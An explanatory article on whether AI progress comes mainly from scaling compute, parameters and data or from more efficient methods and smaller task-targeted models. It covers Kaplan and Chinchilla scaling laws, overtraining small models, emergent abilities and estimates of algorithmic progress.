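# Scaling up or building efficiently: where AI capability comes from, and what smaller task-targeted systems change

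## The two positions and the terms they use

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do. Since about 2010, capability has risen alongside the amount of computation developers use for training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimated that this amount doubled about every six months for the largest models. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in capability it explains. Advocates of scaling attribute most progress to larger models, more data and more computation, and expect further increases in these to bring further progress. Advocates of efficiency give more credit to better data, better methods and systems built for a specific task. Few people hold purely one view or the other, and much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different claims.

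### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. "Model size" means the number of parameters. The language model GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion. A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, it might handle "unhelpful" as "un", "help" and "ful".

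Training starts from random parameters. The model predicts the next token in a text, a formula scores the prediction, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve it. This repeats across all the training text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes, about 6 × parameters × training tokens for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts GPT-3's training compute at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Dividing that by six times GPT-3's 175 billion parameters gives roughly 300 billion training tokens. Inference compute is what the trained model uses for each answer, roughly two operations per parameter per token. A 500-token answer from GPT-3 takes about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations, so the training run used as much arithmetic as 1.8 billion such answers.

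Three measures of quality recur in the debate. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that developers held back from training, so lower is better. By Gwern's figures, guessing characters at random gives a loss of 8 bits per character, and people achieve about 0.7. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a model that correctly answers 620 of a thousand arithmetic questions scores 62%. A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

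### The case for scale

The case for scale often starts from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page post by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a program by reward). Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, the methods that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with self-play added, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself. Statistical models of speech overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

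Sutton's explanation is that computing power looks fixed within one research project, so expert knowledge is the quickest route to a better result. Over a longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and a method that expert knowledge has made too complicated to use the extra computation stops improving.

He argues against building in human knowledge. He does not object to small models, and the post never mentions parameter counts. The chess machine searched during the game, so its strength came largely from inference compute. His evidence also has limits. He grants that modern vision networks keep convolution, a human-designed assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image, so the line between a general method and built-in knowledge is not sharp. Go also has fixed rules and a definite winner, which let a program generate unlimited training data for itself,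 while translation has no equally definite way to judge an output.

The Indian Express' *‘Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans’* (2026) lists Sutton among the leaders of a group who think that scaling laws have broken down. This is compatible with the post, because someone can believe that general methods with plenty of computation win in the long run and still doubt that enlarging today's language models is the right general method.

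Gwern applied the idea to language models after GPT-3 appeared. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and was trained only to predict the next token of internet text, but it could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams when given a few examples in the prompt. Gwern had expected the gains to tail off by about 100 billion parameters, but they continued on the earlier trend. Gwern concluded that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data.

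The supporting argument is based on how a model's loss falls as it learns. A model first learns letter frequencies, which lowers the loss from 8 bits per character to about 5. Learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4, and at around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. The remaining errors are rare and hard to eliminate. For example, picking "he" or "she" at random where any reader would know the right one adds less than 0.02 bits per character to the loss. Gwern reasons that after the easy gains, the loss can fall further only if the model learns to do things like keep track of who is alive in a story or recognize that ice cream in a freezer does not melt. Gwern also listed ways this could fail: the necessary text might not exist, models might have to be impossibly large, or current architectures might stall at shallow patterns. GPT-3 showed that none of these had stopped progress by 2020,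 but it did not rule them out for later models.

### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, split the hypothesis in two. Their weak form states that loss on held-out data falls as a power law of training compute, L = aC⁻ᵏ, where a and k are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Their strong form states that new cognitive abilities appear, suddenly and unpredictably, as the loss falls. (Gwern's "weak scaling hypothesis" is a different idea, that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece.)

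They argue that only the weak form can be proved wrong. It would be false if loss stopped falling as compute grew, or followed some other curve. They put k between 0.1 and 0.35, close to the range they take from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) by Hestness, Narang and colleagues, who measured how error falls as training sets grow. The curve for GPT-3 that Gwern reproduces has k = 0.048, well below that range, so the shape of the curve has held up but not any particular steepness. A small k also means that lowering the loss takes much more compute. With k at 0.048, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 28%. A graph in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* shows the loss halving when compute increases a millionfold.

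Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak form uninteresting on its own, because people care about lower loss only for the abilities they hope it brings. The strong form claims that lower loss does bring those abilities, but they see no way to refute it. If advocates name neither the ability nor the scale at which it will appear, a model's failure to show it never rules out its appearing in a larger one. Gwern comes close to conceding this by answering "I don't know" to the question of what another 30% drop in loss would bring. But the objection applies only to a hypothesis without thresholds. Gwern also guessed that models would master WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, by 10 trillion parameters, and a forecast like that can be refuted.

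Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the benchmark counts only fully correct answers. A model that gets each digit right with probability 0.5 scores 3%. At 0.8 it scores 33%, and at 0.95 it scores 77%, so steady improvement per digit looks like a leap. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo in which apparent jumps in the arithmetic of GPT models disappeared when answers were given partial credit. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that other researchers have replied that exact correctness is what matters in practice, and that it is hard to identify in advance a partial-credit score that predicts it.

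Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that some researchers find task scores follow a straight line after a simple transformation, while others find tasks on which scores jump, or get worse, with scale. The weak form therefore predicts a model's future loss much better than it predicts what the model will be able to do.

### The case for efficiency

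Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher formerly at Google and then Cohere, is among the best-known critics of reliance on scale. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. She points to small recent models that beat much larger older ones, and to techniques that add little training compute. These include fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples, here instructions with good answers), distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one), having a model write out its reasoning, and letting it look up documents. She also holds that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training.

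The methods on her list are less opposed to scale than they may seem. Distillation needs a capable teacher model, which someone has to train. Written-out reasoning uses inference compute because every step adds tokens, and Sutton's argument easily allows for computation to shift from training to use.

By 2026 Hooker was making stronger claims. She told The Indian Express that scaling laws "are broken now", and in Hindustan Times' *‘Firms need to move to adaptive, energy-efficient AI models’* (2026) she said the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, was saturated. She has a stake in the matter because investors put $50 million into her start-up, Adaption Labs, on the premise that efficient, self-learning methods will produce the best models, according to Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom* (2026).

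She also told Observer that no frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most capable general models, would quadruple the size of its model in the next year. This prediction is a weaker test than it appears, because it could come true even if scaling continued at its old pace. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) summarises the "Chinchilla" recipe of 2022 as 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that recipe, a model with four times the parameters needs four times the text and sixteen times the compute. With compute doubling every six months, that increase takes two years.

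Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also criticize the idea that scale will suffice, but they have been more cautious about saying that scaling is over. In late 2024, many people in the industry were declaring model scaling dead and saying that inference compute would replace it. Even Ilya Sutskever, perhaps the most notable proponent of scaling, said that the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery". Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, judged that it was too early to declare model scaling dead.

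A separate argument for smaller systems is that many uses of AI repeat one narrow task, such as sorting invoices, and a system for that task does not need to be able to write poetry. Hooker told Hindustan Times that 90% of users' requests are simple and should use less compute, but she gave no source for the figure. The same reasoning applies to agents, which are programs that call a model many times to complete one piece of work, because many of those calls are routine. Sutton's history does not count against this argument. The systems that lost in his cases had human expertise written into them by hand, whereas a developer can train a small invoice-sorter with the same general learning method as a large model.

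### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about scale and efficiency mix up four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Scale causes progress. With methods held fixed, more parameters, data and compute make models more capable.
2. Scale is enough. Enlarging present methods will eventually produce any ability that people want, without new ideas.
3. The same ability gets cheaper. With better data and methods, developers can match an earlier result with less compute.
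4. A narrow system can be better for a narrow job. On one stated task it can match or beat a general model, often at lower cost.

A person can accept the first, third and fourth and reject the second, as the power law shows. The law gives the loss as L = a(gC)⁻ᵏ, where C is training compute and g is how many times more operations older methods would need to reach the same loss. Researchers call g the compute-equivalent gain and the product gC effective compute. A developer can raise both C and g. Raising C lowers the loss, so scale causes progress. Raising g also lowers the loss, and it lets a developer reach the old loss with only C/g operations, so the same ability takes less compute.

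The claim that scale is enough means that g can stay at its current value. With g fixed and k near 0.05, each halving of the loss takes about a million times more compute, and there may not be enough money or chips for that. Training text may also run out first, or a lower loss may not produce the ability people want. A narrow system's advantage is measured by its score and cost on one task, so it can exist regardless of the shape of the general curve.

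In practice, g depends on scale, because some methods help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, an architecture that uses only some of its parameters for each token. In the example, the gain is 1.1 times in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer has to train at large scale before such methods improve efficiency much.

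The distinctions also affect what a comparison between models proves. When a small model from 2024 beats a large one from 2022, that supports the claim that a given level of ability takes fewer resources over time. It does not show that scale has stopped mattering, because the two models differ in method as well as size. Testing that would require comparing the small model with a larger one built by the 2024 method. GPT-3's lead over GPT-2 is evidence that scale causes progress, but hardly any evidence that scale is enough.

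### Four senses of "small"

"Small" can mean few parameters, little training compute, cheap to run, or narrow in task. A model with 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's count, takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, more than twice GPT-3's total. If it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, it uses over four times the inference compute that GPT-3 uses for a 500-token answer. By contrast, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters that uses 20 billion of them for any one token needs about a ninth of GPT-3's operations per token, but the machines that run it must hold all trillion parameters in memory.

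A large model need not be trained on a large body of text either. Vegesna and colleagues fit a scaling law for fixed data and growing compute. For 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, their law gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as the 250 billion under the Chinchilla recipe, spread over several models that work together. That compute budget is about 300,000 times GPT-3's, so the figure is a very long extrapolation.

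Narrowness is independent of the other three. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, could only play chess, but it needed special hardware and an enormous search. A developer today can fine-tune one of the largest general models until it is good for little except reviewing contracts, but it will still cost as much to run.

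## How error falls as models, data and compute grow

The power law L = aC⁻ᵏ treats compute as a single quantity, but a developer with a fixed compute budget still has to divide it. The same number of operations can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of text. Researchers have proposed two well-known ways to split the budget, and the later one changed how developers build language models.

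### Kaplan's laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, with exponents of 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050, as long as the other factors were not limiting performance. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by about 6%, and doubling the compute by about 3%. The network's shape mattered much less than its size. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss.

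Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute (C) on a larger model, with parameters growing as C⁰·⁷³ and tokens as C⁰·²⁷. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. They favored larger models even though loss falls faster with data than with parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model learns more from each token, so it needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

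Developers followed this advice for about two years. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both trained on about as much text as GPT-3, roughly 300 billion tokens.

### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that existing large language models were far too large for their compute budgets. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute and varied the model size. The loss first fell as the models got larger, then rose again, because the largest models used up the budget before processing enough text. The best number of parameters and of training tokens each grew roughly as the square root of compute. Under this rule, ten times the compute calls for a model about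 three times larger, trained on about three times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually on a schedule, and training works best if it reaches its lowest point as the text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their runs, which made short runs look less effective than they were. For example, a model measured after 20 billion tokens on a schedule meant for 130 billion still has a high learning rate, so its loss is worse than in a run planned for 20 billion.

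Another explanation is that Kaplan and colleagues studied very small models and did not count embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers a network works with. These make up a large share of the parameters in a very small model. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan studied, left out the embedding parameters, and roughly reproduced Kaplan's exponent. If this explanation is right, the two laws mostly agree about small models, and Kaplan's advice fails when developers extend it to large ones.

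Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla needs about a quarter of the compute per token to run, so the better split also improved efficiency. The two models differed slightly in other ways, including the algorithm that adjusted their parameters. But in a more closely matched test at 10²¹ operations, a model of 2.80 billion parameters, sized by the new rule, reached a lower loss than one of 4.74 billion, sized by Kaplan's.

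### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to the final losses of their runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

- L is the predicted loss per token, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no reader can be sure what name a novelist will give a new character.
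- A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. A sets its size and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, with B and β playing the same roles.

The last two terms together are the reducible error, the part that a larger model or more text can remove.

The 2022 paper gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce these constants. Lacking the original data, they recovered 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. The published constants fitted those runs poorly and implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla, and their other two methods also supported about 20.

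There were two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it found the best constants, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which implies about 20 tokens per parameter.

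The table shows three ways to split Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10²³ operations, calculated with the formula. The two middle columns use the revised constants, and the last column uses the original, unrounded constants.

| Parameters and tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited data | Total loss, revised constants | Total loss, original constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
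| 280 billion and 350 billion | 1.25 | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 | 1.958 |
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| 17.5 billion and 5.6 trillion | 320 | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 | 1.926 |

With the revised constants, the middle split gives the lowest loss, by about 0.02 nats. That is only 1% of the total loss, but most of the total is E, which is irreducible. A developer who split the compute well could match either of the other two models with about half as much compute. With the original constants, the smallest model comes within 0.005 nats of the middle one, so an error in fitting the constants can noticeably change the advice on how to split compute.

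The constants are still uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. A refit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) put β at about 0.46. How well a formula predicts loss also depends on the range of tokens-per-parameter ratios in the runs used to fit it. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), versions of the Chinchilla formula fitted at a single ratio explained on average 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios, and Kaplan's formula explained 50%.

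The form of the equation may also need to change. The Chinchilla formula assumes that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. A formula in *Skaling* (2026) drops that assumption, and on one large set of training runs it predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error. The two formulas were about equally accurate for the most distant predictions.

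### Why developers train small models past the optimum

The Chinchilla rule finds the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it leaves out the compute needed to use the model afterwards. A model in use performs about 2N operations per token, so its lifetime compute is about 6ND + 2NU, where U is the number of tokens it will handle after training. If U is large, a developer can save compute overall by training a smaller model for longer.

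In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated how to reach a given loss with the least total compute for different amounts of use. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to handle 2 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model can match that quality if trained on more text. It saves 2.4 × 10²² operations in use and needs about 0.7 × 10²² more in training, so total compute falls by 17%. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which reduces total compute by 28%. The change is small with light use. At 100 billion tokens, the best replacement for a 7-billion-parameter model has 6 billion parameters.

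Developers have gone much further than this. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to check whether small models keep improving at such ratios. The loss of a 150-million-parameter model was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter. Larger models, trained on up to 1,000 tokens per parameter, showed no plateau either. However, loss fell more slowly at high ratios than a formula fitted only to ordinary ratios would predict. The savings above rely on the original Chinchilla constants, which came from ordinary ratios, so the real savings may be smaller. Before training a model, a developer also has to guess how much people will use it.

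Repeated attempts strengthen the case for small models. Suppose a large model solves a problem 50% of the time, and a model a quarter of its size solves it 30% of the time. The small model can make four attempts for the same inference compute, and if the attempts are independent, at least one is right 76% of the time. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) added the number of attempts to the scaling law and found that the best models were much smaller and trained on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They then trained such models, which did better than Chinchilla-style models given the same inference compute.

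Their models all had fewer than 1 billion parameters, so applying the result to the largest systems is a long extrapolation. Their score also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but in practice someone needs a way to pick out the right answer, such as running tests on code.

### What it costs to halve the error

If a developer always splits compute in the best way, the reducible error falls as C^(−αβ/(α + β)). The original Chinchilla constants give an exponent of about 0.154, so halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.154), or roughly 90, times as much compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure to show how steep the diminishing returns are. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give an exponent of about 0.178, which lowers the multiple to about 49. Even so, for the middle model in the table, halving the reducible error would lower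 the total loss only from 1.974 to 1.896.

In *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord makes the broader argument that accuracy improves very slowly as compute grows. On Kaplan's curve, halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, as Ord does, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable when the compute it needs grows so steeply. Ord also notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, people would expect a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources, and would worry if each further improvement needed another 70-fold increase.

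The million-fold figure is for halving the whole loss, because Kaplan's formula has no E, while the 90-fold figure is for halving only the part above E. Ord adds that Chinchilla's results look even worse, because the loss falls more slowly at high compute than a power law would predict. An irreducible term would by itself produce this slowdown, since the total loss levels off as it approaches E. So at least part of the slowdown may come from the unpredictability of text, which no method could overcome.

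Ord distinguishes progress per year, which has been impressive, from progress per unit of compute, which has been poor, but he does not conclude that scaling is a mistake. AI companies had room to increase their spending many times over, and the value of a more accurate model could rise much faster than its accuracy. If the revenue from each model pays for the next, a company can keep scaling until it runs short of something else, such as electricity or chips.

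One reply to the paradox is that compute has grown exponentially. If it doubles every six months, it grows 90-fold in a little over three years, and the reducible error would halve each time it did so, for as long as someone could pay for the growth.

Small reductions in error can also make much longer tasks possible. Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple model in which a task consists of many independent steps and fails if any step fails. With a 1% chance of error per step, a system has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 0.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the system can complete, and this length, unlike a test score, has no upper limit.

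This makes scaling more valuable for some uses than others. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% helps little when a programmer checks an AI system's work every few steps, but it doubles the length of the project the programmer can hand over whole. This calculation is idealized, because real errors are not independent and a system can sometimes notice and fix its own mistakes. If error per step falls in proportion to the reducible loss, doubling the length of a task takes 49 to 90 times the compute. Any faster growth in task length has to come from better methods or from training aimed at long tasks.

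### From loss to abilities

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a leap, as with the five-digit sums, and the same arithmetic links benchmark scores to compute. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and every token has to be right. Fogelson and colleagues, extending work by Schaeffer and colleagues, approximate the chance of getting each token right as e⁻ᴸ, where L here is the reducible loss per token. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then e⁻²⁰ᴸ. At a reducible loss of 0.4, the system scores 0.03%. With each halving of the loss, the score rises to 1.8%, 14%, 37%, 61%, 78% and then 88%.

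Each halving takes the same multiple of compute, so these scores form an S-curve when plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. They stay near zero, climb steeply and then level off near 100%. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies that found similar curves on real benchmarks, including MMLU.

The dispute over emergent abilities is about how to interpret the steep part of such curves. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in large models. *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026) summarizes their findings: on tasks such as modular arithmetic, models trained with less than about 10²² operations did little better than chance, and scores rose sharply at around 10²³. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring creates such jumps. The S-curve supports them insofar as a score can rise sharply without a sudden change inside the model. But their explanation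 works best for long answers that must be exactly right, and less well for MMLU, where the answer is one of four choices.

Even if abilities develop smoothly, predicting when they will become useful can be hard. On a benchmark of a thousand questions, a model with a true success rate of 0.03% will usually get none right, and so will a model that is ten times worse. A developer who sees only those scores cannot tell which model is about to improve. Small errors in a forecast of loss also add up over a long answer. The best split in the table had a loss 0.018 nats per token lower than the largest model's. If that difference applied to every token of a 100-token answer, the better model would be about six times as likely to get the whole answer right.

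Loss is easier to predict than individual skills partly because it is an average over many tokens, so gains on some kinds of text make up for slow progress on others. A single skill may depend on a small share of the text. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection, but on MMLU it did better in only 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Sardana and colleagues found that an average over many benchmarks followed the loss closely, while the averages for separate categories of task were less consistent. A group of 73 human forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU. They expected the best score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

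### What developers must get right first

These laws describe models that already train well. If part of the training process is badly designed, adding parameters or data may achieve very little.

The training objective has to keep rewarding the model for learning more. Next-token prediction does this well because the model can keep lowering its loss only by predicting text better. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs could succeed using a few visual features, leaving a larger version little more to learn.

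The data also has to contain enough to learn. A model soon learns all it can from very simple data, and random data has no patterns. The text should resemble the work people want the model to do. Most web pages contain no advanced mathematics, so a model trained on them can lower its loss a great deal by learning about celebrities and the habits of internet forums before it gets much better at mathematics.

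The network must stay numerically stable as it grows. If each of 100 layers made the signals passing through it 10% larger, they would end up nearly 14,000 times as large. If each made them 10% smaller, almost nothing would be left. To prevent this, modern networks rescale the signals and include connections that carry them past layers.

Settings such as the learning rate also matter. Hoffmann and colleagues found that performance clearly worsened when they planned the learning rate for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one. Trying many settings on the largest models takes too much compute, so developers need reliable ways to carry over settings from smaller ones.

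Some mistakes also become harmful only at scale. For example, a programming error might leak a little information about later tokens into the model's input. A small model may be unable to use the leak, so trial runs look normal. A larger model can learn to use it instead of predicting the text. Its training loss then falls, but it writes badly because there are no later tokens to leak when it generates text.

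## How much of past progress came from compute

Developers have changed their methods and increased their compute at the same time. To separate the two contributions, researchers have to estimate how well old methods would have worked with recent amounts of compute, or recent methods with earlier amounts, because hardly anyone has trained such models.

### Compute-equivalent gain

If a developer needs 6 × 10²¹ operations to reach a given loss with an old method and 2 × 10²¹ with a new one, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 3. For example, developers in 2019 could match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 1/44 of the compute, a gain of 44.

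The gain from a new method can depend on scale, as in Davidson's example of mixture of experts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C). A model trained with the new method and C/f(C) operations performs as well as one trained with the old method and C operations. A single figure such as "3 times" is the value of f at one amount of compute.

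Gains from compute and better methods multiply, so researchers usually use logarithms to divide the credit between them. If better methods give a 10-fold gain and compute grows 1,000-fold, effective compute rises 10,000-fold. Compute accounts for three of those four factors of ten, so it gets 75% of the credit.

### The historical record

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, and had enough information to use 231 of them. They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters, N, with an effective number that grows with the publication date:

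N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ is the rate at which methods improve. Training tokens are adjusted in the same way. Under this formula, a model published in 2020 counts as larger than a model of the same size published in 2015, and the data determine how much larger.

In their preferred version, better methods doubled effective compute every 6.1 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. The median across all versions was 7.5 months. At that rate, effective compute would have doubled 14.4 times from 2014 to 2023, a gain of about 22,000-fold. The compute that developers actually used grew about a million-fold over the same years. On a log scale, compute therefore accounted for about 58% of the growth in effective compute.

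Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide up the improvement in the models' predictions directly. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this method, compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement. Larger models and more data supplied 76% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, and 93% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

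The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data, because nobody in 2014 trained language models with the compute of 2023. Their formula assumes that an innovation helps equally at every scale and that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that the second assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. The formula also cannot separate better algorithms from better data.

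Other historical estimates of the gains from better methods disagree widely. Epoch AI's newsletter, Gradient Updates, compared several and found error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author, who co-wrote some of these estimates, guessed about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates one source of the uncertainty. It estimated how much compute raises capability from families of models that Meta had trained by a common method at several sizes, then attributed the remaining improvement to better methods. The central estimates ran from 4-fold to 8-fold a year, depending on the family and on how the researchers defined the frontier. They attributed more of the improvement to methods when they used a family that appeared to benefit less from compute.

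### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations that make up the 22,000-fold gain. In ablation experiments on a small modern transformer, they replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), the way the network marks word order, the rescaling of its internal signals, and several other components. Most of the newer versions gave less than a 2-fold gain.

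Together, the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7. Improvements can overlap, so if two changes both make training more stable, the second may add little once the first is in place. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

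They then tested whether the gains grow with scale by training transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. With compute C, the loss above an irreducible 1.9 followed these curves:

- Modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's exponent is 0.093 and the LSTM's is 0.067, so to match a transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs compute in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's gain therefore grows as C^0.39, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 at an excess loss of 3.4 to 29 at an excess loss of 2.5. By contrast, a transformer with four components returned to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's.

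Extending these lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM.

| Change | Gain | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other innovations included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The first two changes depend on scale and together account for 88% of the gain. The 3.7-fold figure comes from the original Chinchilla formula, not an experiment, and assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's advice.

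The result partly supports Toby Ord's argument in Forethought that yearly algorithmic progress lowers the constant in a scaling law without improving the exponent, which sets how quality scales with compute. The changes to transformers that Gundlach and colleagues tested fit that description, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the exponent.

The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. With 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the researchers extended its line about 65,000-fold. If the first two changes in the table give a gain of about 1,300, an LSTM would need 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations to match the transformer, so the LSTM line extends to more than 100 million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiments. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total to as little as 485 or as much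 as 35,860, even when the curves still fit the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers have also spent less effort tuning large LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap with transformers.

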